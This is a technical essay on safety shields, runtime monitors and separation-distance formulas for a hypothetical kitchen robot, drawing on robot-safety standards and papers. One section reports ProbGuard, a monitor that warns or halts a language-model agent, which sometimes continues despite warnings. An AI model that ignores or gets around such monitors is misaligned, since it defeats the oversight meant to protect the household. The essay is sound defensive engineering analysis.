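In a game of this kind, a rare event counts as much as a common one. *YAP* (Gleirscher, 2020), by contrast, presents a research tool that takes probabilities and costs into account when helping engineers turn a risk assessment into a controller. *Safety Controller Synthesis for Collaborative Robots* (Gleirscher and Calinescu, 2020) applies the tool to a work cell at a British company, where an operator places parts on a workbench and a robot arm carries them to a spot welder. In the existing cell, a range finder and a light barrier trigger an emergency stop if someone approaches the welder or reaches onto the bench while the machines are active.

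Gleirscher and Calinescu's analysis replaces this single response with several. For each hazard they write a mitigation, which is what the controller does, and a resumption, which is how the cell returns to normal work:

| Hazard | Mitigation | Resumption |
|---|---|---|
| The operator and the robot use the workbench at the same time | The robot stops but stays powered | After the operator leaves the bench |
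| The operator reaches onto the bench while the robot is elsewhere | If the robot brings a part to the bench, it limits its power and force | After the operator leaves the bench |
| The operator enters the protected area while the robot is moving or the welder is on | The welder switches off, and the robot adapts its speed to the operator's distance | After the operator leaves and acknowledges a notice |
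| The operator is close to the welding spot while both machines are working | The welder switches off, and the robot stops but stays powered | After the operator leaves and completes a reset |

Hazard entries tend to omit how the robot should resume work, as well as how it should mitigate the hazard. The kitchen formulas treat resumption only crudely, requiring the robot to rest for at least one second after the person has left.

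To choose among possible controllers, the engineers build a Markov decision process, a model in which each action has possible outcomes with given probabilities. The model includes human error. In Gleirscher's example, an operator who should stay out of the cell decides to enter it 20% of the time. The engineers also score each action for risk and for other effects, such as annoying the operator or using energy.

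YAP uses relative scores for changes between activities or safety modes, because the absolute risk is often unknown. For example, going from welding to exchanging a part improves the risk level by 2, while going from a powered stop to moving at an adapted speed worsens it by 2. The engineers can enter several mitigations for one hazard. The probabilistic model checker PRISM then selects a controller that meets the safety requirements and is Pareto-optimal, meaning that no alternative does better on one performance measure without doing worse on another. The engineers then use PRISM to verify further safety properties of the selected controller.

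The method makes explicit the trade-offs that engineers would otherwise settle by intuition, but the choice of controller is only as good as the scores and probabilities it is based on. A factory could observe how often its operators enter a cell when they shouldn't, but a manufacturer of kitchen robots would need similar figures for toddlers, guests and dogs in homes where it has no data.

### Two kitchen constraints that conflict

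Suppose the kitchen robot's arm is carrying a full cup of tea at 1 metre per second when someone reaches across the worktop. Two constraints apply:

- Stop for a person: G(in_path → F[0,0.2] G[0,1] still)
- Do not brake hard with hot liquid: G(hot → braking ≤ 2)

Here "braking" is the arm's deceleration in metres per second squared, and the limit of 2 is a placeholder. To stop from 1 metre per second within 0.2 seconds, the arm has to decelerate at 5 or more, so the robot cannot avoid violating one of the constraints.

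SMOF handles each invariant separately, so it could find a good solution for each constraint and miss the conflict until the models are merged. The model checker then detects obvious contradictions, such as increasing and decreasing the same variable. Engineers have to list less obvious pairs of incompatible interventions themselves, and the model checker tests whether the robot could ever need both at once. The four airfield rules passed this test. In the kitchen, an engineer would have to think of listing "stop the arm hard" and "limit the braking" as incompatible.

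The table compares four ways to resolve the conflict, assuming constant deceleration and leaving out the time needed to detect the person.

| Solution | Speed with a full cup | Time to stop | Distance travelled | Disadvantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The person takes priority | 1 m/s | 0.2 s | 10 cm | Tea may spill, possibly onto the person |
| The drink takes priority | 1 m/s | 0.5 s | 25 cm | The arm may hit the person |
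| A lid allows hard braking | 1 m/s | 0.2 s | 10 cm | Every cup needs a lid that fits |
| The arm carries hot drinks slowly | 0.4 m/s | 0.2 s | 4 cm | Each movement takes two and a half times as long |

#### Ordering by severity

A priority rule always gives the robot something to do, and it needs no new equipment. Tsai and colleagues would have the robot avoid the person first and then limit the spill. This is sensible if the arm is heavy and the tea is lukewarm, but if the arm is padded and the tea has just boiled, a scald is much more serious than a bump, particularly for a small child. The severity rating in a hazard log can't determine the right order because it describes the hazard in general, not the particular cup and person. One of the two harms may also still happen under a fixed order, so a priority rule works best as a last resort.

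#### Adding or improving an intervention

A lid removes the conflict, and a better way of stopping can reduce it. Tsai and colleagues cite an experiment in which a fixed robot arm carrying water stopped in 0.73 seconds, and the water tilted by 22.3 degrees and spilled. When the controller accounted for the liquid's motion, the arm took 0.87 seconds to stop and the water tilted by only 5.3 degrees. The experiment covered a single trajectory, but it suggests that a robot may be able to avoid a spill by starting to brake slightly earlier.

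The robot could also combine two kinds of stop. Masson describes a proposal by Kane and Koopman (2013) in which a system tries a soft stop first, then a reliable hard stop if it has not reached a safe state. The soft stop is part of the main controller, so it will not work if that controller has failed. In the kitchen, the arm could begin a gentle stop when a person approaches and brake hard only if they keep coming.

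Carrying hot drinks more slowly is probably the best option in the table for most families. It needs no new intervention, and shield synthesis would find it if the engineers put both constraints into the same game. When the arm carries a full cup at 1 metre per second, the environment can win by sending a person into its path, so this state is outside the winning region. At a deceleration of 2 metres per second squared, the arm can slow by 0.4 metres per second in 0.2 seconds. The shield would prevent the conflict by keeping the arm at or below 0.4 metres per second whenever it carries a hot drink.

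#### Weakening a constraint

Sometimes designers can't find a better intervention and have to relax one of the constraints, as KUKA did when it accepted that parts might fall from a tilted box inside the storage area. Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues (2025) automate this step in *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning*. Their specifications use GR(1), a restricted form of LTL that separates assumptions about the environment from guarantees the system must keep.

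One of their examples is a pump in a mine. The pump must run when the water is high, or the mine will flood, and it must be off when there is methane, or the gas may explode. The two guarantees are compatible only under the assumption that high water and methane never occur together:

- G(highwater → X pump)
- G(methane → X ¬pump)
- Assumption: G(¬highwater ∨ ¬methane)

When a monitor detects high water and methane at the same time, a learning program weakens the assumption to allow for this. A synthesis tool then checks whether the system can still keep its guarantees. In this case the system cannot, so the program also weakens a guarantee, which now requires the pump to run at the next step only if the water is high and there is no methane: G((highwater ∧ ¬methane) → X pump).

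In simulated tests where the assumption failed, a learning agent with this adaptive shield satisfied the repaired guarantees every time, while an agent whose shield kept the original specification never did. This result is less impressive than it seems because success was judged by the weakened rule, so a run in which the water stays high while there is methane can still count. To ensure that the water eventually goes down, Georgescu and colleagues had to assume that the methane repeatedly clears for two steps in a row.

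The program's proof of soundness shows that the system can keep the repaired guarantees and that they are no stricter than the originals. It doesn't settle the most important choice, which is which guarantee to weaken. A repair that let the pump run in methane whenever the water is high would meet the same conditions, but it might cause an explosion in the mine. Someone who knows the severity of each hazard therefore has to approve the repair.

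The two braking constraints in the kitchen depend on a similar hidden assumption, that nobody enters the arm's path while it carries a hot drink at speed. Repairing them while the robot works would be risky, because Georgescu and colleagues' system pauses the agent during a repair, and the robot cannot pause safely with a full cup. Engineers could instead run the repair program during design, on invented traces, and have the analysts review each change.

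Weakening works well when the constraint that gives way concerns convenience. An earlier formula required the robot to deliver requested tea within two minutes, which was impossible if a toddler sat down at its wheels. The following version removes the conflict and leaves the safety constraint untouched:

G((requested ∧ ¬near) → F[0,120] (delivered ∨ near))

If the toddler arrives, the robot no longer has to meet the deadline. When the toddler leaves, the request still stands and a new two-minute deadline starts. This prevents scalding, but a toddler who keeps running past could postpone the tea indefinitely.

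### Acting on a predicted risk

The margins so far have been fixed speeds, distances or times, but *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) uses a predicted probability. It records an agent carrying out tasks, describes each moment with a few true-or-false predicates, and counts how often one combination of values follows another. These counts give a Markov chain, a model in which the chance of each next state depends only on the current one. While the agent works, the monitor looks up the probability that the agent will remain safe, given its current state, and intervenes if this falls below a threshold.

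ProbGuard's main example resembles UCA-2: the agent may be out of the kitchen for at most 10 minutes while the stove is on. A conventional monitor with no margin would report a violation when the 10 minutes were up. ProbGuard can intervene when the agent is about to leave, if past runs suggest that it often fails to return in time. In one illustration, the probability of staying safe is 0.86, below the threshold of 0.9, so the monitor adds a warning to the language model's prompt.

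Wang and colleagues tested this on simulated household tasks with GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. The monitor either ended the task or added a warning and let the model reconsider.

| Response | Threshold | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | None | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| End the task | 0.3 | 29.17% | 48.96% |
| End the task | 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% |
| End the task | 0.7 | 5.20% | 20.31% |
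| End the task | 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% |
| Warn the model | 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% |

With the strictest threshold, ending the task lowered the share of unsafe runs by 38 percentage points but also lowered the share of completed tasks by 49 points. A family would soon switch such a monitor off. Warnings preserved most of the robot's usefulness but left one run in seven unsafe, because the model can continue despite a warning. Ending a task may also be less safe in a real kitchen than in these results, because a robot that stops just after lighting the hob leaves it on.

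Wang and colleagues measured false alarms in a separate set of driving simulations. At a threshold of 0.3, the monitor raised no false alarms, but its average warning time ranged from 15.84 seconds in one scenario to 0.01 seconds in another, which is too short to be useful. At 0.7, it warned up to 38.66 seconds ahead but also raised an alarm in every safe run. A fixed margin involves the same trade-off between early warnings and false alarms. ProbGuard's advantage is that it can learn the connection between a state and a later hazard when nobody knows how to calculate it.

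The probabilities are rough. Wang and colleagues used 30 recorded runs per task, but calculated that a formal guarantee of accuracy would require hundreds or more. The chain also models only the agent that produced the recordings, so a manufacturer that replaced the robot's language model would need to record new runs. A threshold of 0.9 allows a predicted risk of up to 10%, which is far too high when the hazard is scalding a child.

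*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* discusses shields that allow an action if the system could still keep the total risk below a limit by acting as safely as possible afterwards. A robot that takes a slightly risky action at every step passes this check each time, but these small risks can add up to more than the limit.

Predicted risk therefore suits slow hazards with a dependable backup. In UCA-3 the robot has only a fraction of a second, so a fixed margin with a tested stop is better. For the unattended hob, a ProbGuard-style warning could alert the language model to the pan before the robot leaves the kitchen. If the model did not act on the warning, the shield's 60-second timer would still turn the hob off.

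## Giving "too close" a number

The formulas for UCA-1 use "near" as a predicate that is either true or false, so somebody has to choose the distance at which it changes, because ordinary usage doesn't specify it. Most parents would call a full cup of tea 10 centimetres from a toddler too close and one 3 metres away fine, but sensible parents would hesitate or disagree about some distances in between, even if they measured them more precisely. Philosophers call this vagueness of degree. The word depends on a quantity that changes smoothly, and a single centimetre never seems to turn a safe distance into a dangerous one.

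A fixed number would also often be wrong, because the right distance depends on how fast the robot is moving, how quickly it can stop, what it is carrying and who is nearby. The robot safety standard ISO 10218-2 (2025) contrasts a small harmful load, such as a hot metal bolt, with a large harmless one, such as a box of paper tissues. Tsai and colleagues cite an experiment in which a safety filter restricted a robot arm's movements differently depending on whether the arm carried a cup of water or a dry sponge.

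Engineers setting the threshold can measure how far the robot travels before it stops, but they have to decide how fast a person might approach and whether a bump that hurts without injuring anyone counts as harm. In a good threshold, the measurements and the decisions are separate, so people can question a decision without redoing the measurements.

### Calculating the distance

Industrial engineers use a method called speed and separation monitoring, in which the robot must always be far enough from people to stop before it reaches them. The formula comes from ISO/TS 15066, and the 2025 edition of ISO 10218-2 now covers the separation distance in its Annex L. *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring* gives it as a sum of six distances:

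S = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

Suppose a person walks towards the robot at 1.6 metres per second while the robot moves towards them at 0.5 metres per second. The robot takes 0.1 seconds to react and then brakes at a constant rate for 0.3 seconds.

| Term | Meaning | Calculation | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| S_h | The person's movement until the robot has stopped | 1.6 × (0.1 + 0.3) | 0.640 m |
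| S_r | The robot's movement while it reacts | 0.5 × 0.1 | 0.050 m |
| S_s | The robot's movement while it brakes | 0.5 × 0.3 ÷ 2 | 0.075 m |
| C | How far a body part can reach into the sensor's field before the sensor detects it | Depends on the sensor | Not included |
| Z_d | Error in the person's measured position | Depends on the sensor | Not included |
| Z_r | Error in the robot's measured position | Depends on the robot | Not included |

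The first three terms add up to 0.765 metres. The person's movement accounts for more than four-fifths of this, so the time the robot takes to stop matters more than the distance it covers while stopping. The next table changes one condition at a time.

| Change | Distance before sensor terms |
|---|---|
| None | 0.77 m |
| The cup is empty, so the robot can brake in 0.1 s | 0.48 m |
| A child runs at 3 m/s | 1.33 m |
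| The robot moves at 1 m/s and brakes at the same rate | 1.52 m |
| The robot takes 0.5 s to react | 1.61 m |
| The robot waits 2 s for a language model's reply | 4.76 m |

The second row uses a higher human speed. Bricher and Müller (2025), in *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods*, explain that when no sensor measures the person's speed, engineers assume 1.6 metres per second at distances above half a metre and 2 metres per second below it. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) traces both speeds to ISO 13855, a standard for positioning safety sensors that uses the lower speed for walking and the higher one for a reaching hand or arm.

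The assumed human speed is partly a choice. *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) assumes a maximum of 0.8 metres per second because the workspace was small. With that robot's reaction and stopping times, the usual 1.6 would have added 18 centimetres to the required separation. The lower speed may well be reasonable for someone seated at a bench, but even 1.6 is too low for a kitchen with a running toddler. The ISO 10218 series assumes that the people near the robot are working adults.

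Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*, argue that assuming a constant human speed makes robots halt unnecessarily. Their controller uses the person's measured acceleration to predict how close the person will come while the robot stops. This should reduce unnecessary halts when someone is slowing down or turning away, but the robot then relies on a prediction that can be wrong if the person changes direction.

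Stopping time can also be uncertain. A humanoid robot's stopping time depends on how it keeps its balance and where it is in its stride. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* therefore uses the longest measured stop and does not present the result as a certified distance. The kitchen robot has wheels, which makes this easier, but its engineers should still measure the stop with a full cup. Braking from 0.5 metres per second in 0.3 seconds is a deceleration of about 1.7 metres per second squared, just within the kitchen example's limit of 2 for hot liquid.

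#### From a distance to a speed limit

Engineers can also solve the formula for the robot's speed, as *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025) does. If a is the robot's deceleration, T its reaction time, v_h the person's speed and d the current distance, the highest safe speed is:

v_max = √(v_h² + (aT)² + 2a(d − C)) − aT − v_h

With the kitchen figures and no sensor terms, the robot may move at 0.67 metres per second when the nearest person is 1 metre away and at 0.15 metres per second when they are 40 centimetres away, but it must stand still when they are 20 centimetres away.

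A graded limit makes the vagueness less troublesome. An error of a centimetre changes the robot's speed only slightly, whereas with a single arbitrary threshold it can decide whether the robot works or stops. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) uses a simpler version, in which the robot's speed falls linearly from normal at the edge of a warning field to zero at the edge of a protective field. The designers still have to choose where both fields begin.

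The robot can also recalculate the distance as it works. In *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026), the monitor does this every 0.1 seconds for a sphere around each part of the arm, and the spheres grow when the arm speeds up. Production took 11% longer than it would have with no interventions. That is a modest delay, but it could be longer in a busy family kitchen, since a factory cell is probably emptier.

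#### What the formula leaves out for hot tea

The formula ensures only that the robot has stopped by the time the person reaches it, which could leave no gap between them. That prevents a moving arm from striking someone, but tea spilled during the stop could still land on them. UCA-1 therefore needs an extra term for how far the tea might travel. The analysts could measure how far it splashes when the robot brakes, but they would have to decide whether a few drops on an adult's sleeve are acceptable. A placeholder of 30 centimetres brings the minimum distance to 1.07 metres.

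The calculation also changes the deadline in the formula. The rule for movements under way allowed the drink half a second to come to rest, but the distance was calculated on the assumption that the drink is at rest 0.4 seconds after the person crosses the line. A robot that took the full half second would satisfy the formula but come closer to the person than the analysts intended. The deadline therefore has to be at most 0.4 seconds minus the time the detector needs.

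### Handing over a cup

A distance rule makes a normal handover impossible. The robot must stop before the person's hand arrives, so it cannot hold the cup out to them or follow their hand. Putting the cup on the table avoids the problem and may be the best design for very hot drinks. But someone who cannot easily reach the table needs the robot to come close, and then engineers have to limit how hard it can push instead of how near it can be, a method known in the standards as power and force limiting.

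Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026), in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, show how a limit on force becomes a limit on speed:

1. Researchers at the University of Mainz pressed on 29 places on the bodies of 100 healthy adults until it began to hurt. Such measurements give a maximum force F for each part of the body.
2. The model treats the body's tissue as a spring with stiffness k. The most energy it can absorb without exceeding F is F²/2k.
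3. The arm and the body part are treated as two colliding masses, m_R and m_H. The energy that goes into the spring is ½μv², where v is the speed of the collision and μ = m_R m_H/(m_R + m_H).
4. Setting the two energies equal gives v_max = F/√(kμ).

In an invented example, the force limit is 100 newtons and the stiffness is 50,000 newtons per metre. The robot's effective mass is its load plus half its moving mass, so a 7-kilogram arm holding a half-kilogram mug has an effective mass of 4 kilograms. ISO/TS 15066 gives a person's forearm an effective mass of 2 kilograms. With these values, the arm may touch the forearm at up to 0.39 metres per second.

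A forearm trapped against the worktop cannot move away and has to absorb all the energy. Zanella and colleagues recommend treating the person's mass as infinite in this case, which lowers the limit to 0.22 metres per second. The definitions in ISO/TS 15066, reproduced on the website Certifico, similarly distinguish quasi-static contact, where something can clamp the body part, from transient contact, where the person can pull away. For contacts shorter than half a second, the permitted force is at least twice as high.

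Tests on a real arm can give much lower speeds than the simple model. Bricher and Müller measured the forces from a KUKA arm during a screwdriving task and applied the stricter limits for clamped contact. They got speeds of 0.1 metres per second for the hands, lower arms and chest, and 0.05 for the head. Their figures apply only to that task and tool, but they suggest that engineers shouldn't rely on the model alone.

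The shape of the object also matters. Many of the limits are really limits on pressure, and Zanella and colleagues note that doubling the contact area doubles the permitted speed. A smaller area lowers the permitted speed, which matters when a robot hands over a knife, because the point has almost no area.

Setting these limits also involves deciding what safety means. Zanella and colleagues ask whether it should mean the absence of injury or also of pain and discomfort. The standard's limits are based on the onset of pain, which is more cautious than basing them on injury because pain usually begins well before injury. But the measurements came from healthy adults, so they do not establish what is safe for a toddler or a frail older person.

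Force limits also don't address scalding. An arm that nudges someone at 0.1 metres per second may cause no pain and still tip tea over them. The kitchen rule therefore has to distinguish the person who is taking the cup from everyone else:

- G((hot ∧ near_other) → ¬start)
- G((hot ∧ near_recipient) → speed ≤ 0.1)

The formula for movements under way needs the same change. The robot keeps its full distance from the toddler while slowly passing the cup to the parent, provided it can tell the two apart. If the toddler is on the parent's lap, the first formula correctly prevents the handover.

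### Fitting the limit to data

Some limits have no convenient formula. An artificial pancreas must not reduce insulin when there is already too little in the patient's body, but "too little" depends on how that patient responds to insulin. Zhou and colleagues left such limits blank in the rules described earlier, then fitted them to data.

They began with an STPA-style list of unsafe combinations of context and command. At first, they needed to know only which variables mattered and in which direction. They then turned each combination into an STL template with an unknown number β as the limit, such as the level that counts as "low" insulin.

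To find β, they needed examples of things going wrong. They ran two artificial pancreas controllers with simulated patients and corrupted the controllers' variables, for instance by setting a value to zero, freezing it or pushing it to its maximum. Testing 882 faults on each of 20 patients produced 17,640 simulations of about 12 hours each. A hazard occurred in 34% of the runs on one simulator and 39% on the other.

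The fitting program then searched for the tightest limit that still covered the hazardous runs. If β is too strict, the monitor raises false alarms, and if it is too lenient, the monitor misses hazards. An ordinary error measure penalises both mistakes equally and can lead to a limit that just misses some hazards. Zhou and colleagues used a measure whose penalty rises exponentially as the limit becomes too lenient but only about linearly as it becomes too strict.

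They compared monitors by F1 score, which combines missed hazards and false alarms into one number, with 1 as a perfect score.

| Monitor | F1, first simulator | F1, second simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Rules from medical guidelines | 0.73 | 0.41 |
| Prediction with a model of the patient | 0.73 | 0.96 |
| Context rules without fitted limits | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Context rules with fitted limits | 0.97 | 0.98 |

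The paper's headline result is an increase in F1 of "up to 1.4 times", from 0.41 to 0.98 (141%). This makes the method look better than it is, because the guideline monitor it was compared with raised an alarm at almost every reading on that simulator. The same rules without fitted limits are a more informative baseline, and fitting improved their score by 13 to 15%. On the second simulator, the patient model scored almost as well as the fitted rules.

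Fitting the limits to each patient also reduced missed hazards. For the three patients with reported results, limits learned from other patients missed 21 to 28% of hazards, while personal limits missed at most 2%. This suggests that a safe limit can depend on the person, though three patients is a small sample and each set of personal limits requires data on that patient.

Detecting hazards early did not guarantee preventing them. The fitted monitor warned of hazards about two hours ahead on average, but when it also corrected the controller's commands, it prevented only 54% of them and caused eight new ones. One reason is that an insulin pump can add insulin but cannot remove it. A decision tree, a simple kind of learned model, warned even earlier but prevented only 40% of the hazards and caused 227 new ones through false alarms.

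All of these results depend on the glucose sensor working correctly. The faults were in the controller, and the monitor read the same sensor, so a false reading could cause errors in both. The simulated patients also didn't eat or exercise, which made the nights more predictable than real ones.

The learned monitors in the comparison follow a design that Yasar and Alemzadeh proposed for surgical robots in 2020. Zhou and colleagues did not test their fitted STL rules on surgical robots, whose hazards can develop in far less than two hours.

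For the kitchen, a team could use the template G((hot ∧ d < β₁ ∧ closing_speed > β₂) → ¬start) and fit both limits to simulated spills. Recordings of ordinary family life would not be enough. When Zhou and colleagues learned their limits from runs without faults, the monitor gave no alert in 9% of hazardous simulations. A fitted limit also covers only the kinds of accident in the data, whereas the separation formula assumes the worst case. A cautious team would use the distance calculated with that formula as a minimum and use the data only to increase it.

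### Sensor error and flickering

The distance in the formula is a measured one, and a camera's measurements can be some way off. Bricher and Müller compared four methods for finding people with a depth camera:

| Method | Longest delay | Person's movement in that time | Error in depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box around the body | 0.37 s | 0.59 m | 0.40 m |
| Outline of the body | 0.56 s | 0.89 m | 0.33 m |
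| Positions of the joints | 0.31 s | 0.49 m | 0.21 m |
| Outline of each body part | 0.81 s | 1.30 m | 0.15 m |

The delays include the time the robot took to slow down. The most accurate method was also the slowest, and its delay added far more distance than its accuracy saved. The method that used joint positions needed the smallest total distance, but it had trouble with people who were partly hidden. Its depth error of 0.21 metres increases the kitchen distance from 1.07 to about 1.27 metres. That figure still assumes a reaction time of 0.1 seconds, which is optimistic for a camera.

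No margin protects a person the camera misses. Bricher and Müller found that the software did not detect people at all in certain poses. The context table for UCA-1 treats an unknown distance as too close, but a detector that misses a crouching child reports an empty room, not an unknown distance. The robot therefore needs a second kind of sensor, or must move more slowly wherever its view is blocked.

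Small errors also cause trouble at the threshold itself. If someone stands 1.27 metres away and the reading wavers by a few centimetres, "near" switches on and off several times a second, and the robot repeatedly stops and tries to start again. The usual remedy is hysteresis, which means using one threshold to switch on and a more distant one to switch off. In temporal logic, with D as the first threshold and h as the gap between them:

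near = (d < D + h) S (d < D)

A person counts as "near" once they come closer than D, and stays "near" until they are at least D + h away. With a gap h of 15 centimetres, the robot would stop at 1.27 metres and restart at 1.42. The gap should be wider than the normal fluctuation in the readings. It doesn't delay the stop, but it makes the robot wait longer before restarting.

A threshold that depends on the robot's speed can make the robot stop and start repeatedly, even with a perfect sensor. Suppose the robot is moving at 0.5 metres per second and someone comes within the required distance. The robot stops, and because a stationary robot needs less distance, the person is now far enough away. The robot sets off, the required distance grows, and the robot has to stop again. To prevent this, the robot should calculate the restart distance from the speed at which it will resume.

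Each of these additions is reasonable, but together they can leave the robot with little room to work. In a narrow kitchen with two people cooking, someone will nearly always be within 1.42 metres. Making the robot carry tea more slowly is better than trimming the error terms, because a lower speed reduces the distance the robot needs, while trimming the terms doesn't make the camera more accurate.

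### Who answers for the number

In a factory, several parties help set the distance. ISO lists designers, manufacturers, suppliers and integrators among those who have to cooperate. According to *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková et al., 2026), the new edition places more demands on the integrator, who now has to analyse the force, pressure and type of any contact between people and the robot. A family has no integrator, so unless the manufacturer takes on that role, nobody will have checked whether the distance suits a kitchen with a toddler in it.

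For the kitchen robot, the responsibilities might be divided like this:

| Input | How to obtain it | Who answers for it |
|---|---|---|
| Reaction and stopping time with a full cup | Measure the worst case | Manufacturer's engineers |
| Sensor error | Measure it in homes, including with children | Manufacturer's engineers |
| Approach speed | Choose it for the people likely to be present | Safety analysts |
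| Splash distance | Measure the splash, then decide what is acceptable | Safety analysts, with medical advice |
| Contact limit for a handover | Decide between pain and injury, then measure | Safety analysts, with medical advice |
| Extra distance for a particular household | Decide | The family |

The family should be able to increase the distance but not reduce it below the manufacturer's minimum. Otherwise, a parent in a hurry might choose a number that is safe for adults and forget to raise it when a young niece comes to stay. The language model that directs the robot should not be able to change the number at all, because the shield exists partly to catch that model's mistakes.

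## Defining "unattended" and other words about people

Better measurement helps with "too close", because the phrase concerns a distance and people disagree only about how much is enough. "Unattended", which the hob automaton was simply given as an input, doesn't refer to a single quantity. A parent who leaves a pan unattended may have walked out, fallen asleep beside it, put a six-year-old in charge, or assumed that someone else was watching. The word therefore covers attention, competence and responsibility, and no sensor measures any of these. Engineers have to use a proxy, a condition that sensors can detect and that usually matches the word's meaning, though any proxy will be wrong in some kitchens.

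### Open texture

The philosopher Friedrich Waismann introduced the idea of open texture in 1945. A word has open texture if a case could arise in which neither its established use nor the facts settle whether it applies (Shapiro and Roberts, *Open Texture and Analyticity*, 2019). One of Waismann's examples was gold. Chemists can define it precisely, but if a substance passed every test for gold and also gave off a new kind of radiation, they would have to decide whether to call it gold. Waismann held that more accurate rules can remedy vagueness but not open texture, because "we can never fill up all the possible gaps".

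Shapiro and Roberts also quote Simon Blackburn's example of the word "mother", which seemed exact until medicine allowed one woman to supply the egg, another to carry the child and a third to bring it up. They observe that such gaps often appear when an assumption behind a word's normal use fails.

A kitchen robot makes the word "unattended" ambiguous. Until recently, only a person could watch a pan, stir it and turn down the heat. If a robot stirs the soup while the parents are upstairs, the dictionary definition doesn't settle whether the soup is unattended, so somebody has to decide.

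The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart also used the phrase "open texture" in *The Concept of Law* (1961), for general rules whose wording does not settle a particular situation, so that a court has to interpret them. Scholars disagree about whether Hart and Waismann meant the same thing. Thornton (2023), in *Closing In on Open Texture*, argues that they did not, and traces the confusion to the English translation of *Porosität der Begriffe* ("porosity of concepts"), which omitted "of concepts".

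Engineers can run into both problems. Suppose the robot must not leave the kitchen until someone takes over the cooking, and a parent collapses in the hall. The rule's wording is clear, but the engineers who wrote it never considered this case. A court can take months to decide such a question, but a monitor must respond within seconds, so its designers have to choose a default in advance and correct the definition afterwards.

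### A definition for abandoned luggage

Computer vision researchers had to define a similar word, "abandoned", in 2006, when the PETS workshop on surveillance software set a challenge to detect abandoned luggage in seven recordings of actors at a British railway station. *Detecting Abandoned Luggage Items in a Public Space* (Smith, Quelhas and Gatica-Perez, 2006) gives the definitions. The owner is the person who brings the bag into the scene.

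| Status | Condition | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Attended | The owner is touching the bag or within 2 metres of it | None |
| Unattended | The owner is more than 2 metres away | Warning after 30 seconds |
| Abandoned | The owner is more than 3 metres away | Alarm after 30 seconds |

These definitions leave out attention and competence, so an owner asleep on a bench beside a suitcase counts as attending to it. The distinction between "unattended" and "abandoned" made little practical difference, because people who walk away cover the extra metre quickly. In the six recordings with an abandoned bag, the alarm was due at most 1.3 seconds after the warning.

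Smith and colleagues' software tracked everything that moved, picked out small stationary objects as bags, and identified each bag's owner from the tracks around it. It made the right decision about the alarm in six of the seven recordings, usually within about a second of the correct time. The team had tuned a few settings on the same recordings, so the result somewhat overstates the software's accuracy.

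In the recording where the software failed, a man put down his suitcase, a second man joined him, and the first man left. The software took the second man for the owner and never raised an alarm. Smith and colleagues treat this as a tracking error, which it was under the benchmark's definition. But if the first man had asked the second to watch the suitcase, most people would say it was attended.

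Ferryman, Hogg and colleagues (2013), in *Robust abandoned object detection integrating wide area visual surveillance and social context*, compared three definitions of who can attend to a bag. They wrote each definition as a short set of logical rules and tested it on 13 sets of staged recordings, with a distance of 2.5 metres and a wait of only four seconds. People labelled the correct alarms separately for each definition.

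| Who can attend to the bag | Alarms due | Share of due alarms detected | Share of raised alarms that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone nearby | 71 | 23% | 46% |
| The owner | 143 | 34% | 64% |
| The owner or the owner's companions | 107 | 36% | 59% |

The same recordings contain 71, 107 or 143 abandonments, depending on the definition. Two teams working on the public PETS 2006 benchmark read its central term differently. Ferryman and colleagues describe its rule as "anyone nearby", while Smith and colleagues give a rule that refers to the owner.

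Whichever definition Ferryman and colleagues used, the software missed at least about two-thirds of the alarms. They mainly blame the detection and tracking of people in crowded scenes. A more sensible definition is of limited use if the cameras can't supply its inputs. Theirs depended on who belonged with whom, which the software inferred from how people walked.

### How cooking guidance and hob products draw the line

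Fire safety guidance for families doesn't precisely define "unattended". NFPA's *Cooking Safety* (2018), from the American fire safety association, names unattended cooking as the leading cause of kitchen fires and tells people to stay in the kitchen while they fry, boil, grill or broil. It also tells anyone who is sleepy or has been drinking not to use the stove. Pitt County's *Cooking Safety* adds a more lenient rule for simmering, baking and roasting, which is to stay in the home and check the food often. It recommends keeping children at least 3 feet (about 90 centimetres) from the stove.

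The meaning of "unattended" depends on what is in the pan. A parent in the next room is neglecting a pan of hot oil but may be looking after a stew. The robot already has the cooking method when it is doing the cooking. If a parent put the pan on, the robot would have to recognise the method or assume frying.

Products that switch off a hob use much cruder proxies. In an interview with AgeTech Collaborative (2023), the makers of the iGuardStove describe a motion sensor that starts a countdown to cutting the power if nothing moves in the kitchen for five minutes. They chose a motion sensor over cameras to protect older users' privacy. The owner can set the time from 1 to 15 minutes, though iGuardStove advises keeping it short because "a lot can happen" in five minutes (*Auto Shut Off Timer*).

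Motion indicates presence reasonably well but attention poorly. The *iGuardstove* page from West Lothian HSCP, a Scottish health and care body, describes the device as switching off the stove when the user has been "distracted", but a distracted cook who was walking about would keep the power on. According to the iGuardStove manual, the sensor also turns the stove back on when it detects the user's return, with no action by the user. A toddler's movement would probably turn it back on too.

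The European standard for such devices, CENELEC's *Household and similar electrical appliances* (2015), or EN 50615, does not use the word "unattended". It covers devices that cut the power to an electric hob, put out a fire, or do both. Safera, which makes them, describes a test for the first kind that doesn't require anyone to establish whether the cook is paying attention. Pots of water simmer for 20 minutes, and then a pot of oil heats at full power. The device must raise its alarm when the oil is between 200 and 330 °C, which is abnormally hot but below the temperature at which most oils ignite.

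Preston (2015), in *New EU standard for cooker safety products*, gives slightly different temperature limits and warns that devices monitoring a person's presence may react too late to prevent a fire because they must first wait a minimum time. CENELEC's draft amendment, *EN 50615:2015/prA2:2026* (2026), would extend the standard to gas hobs with automatic burner control.

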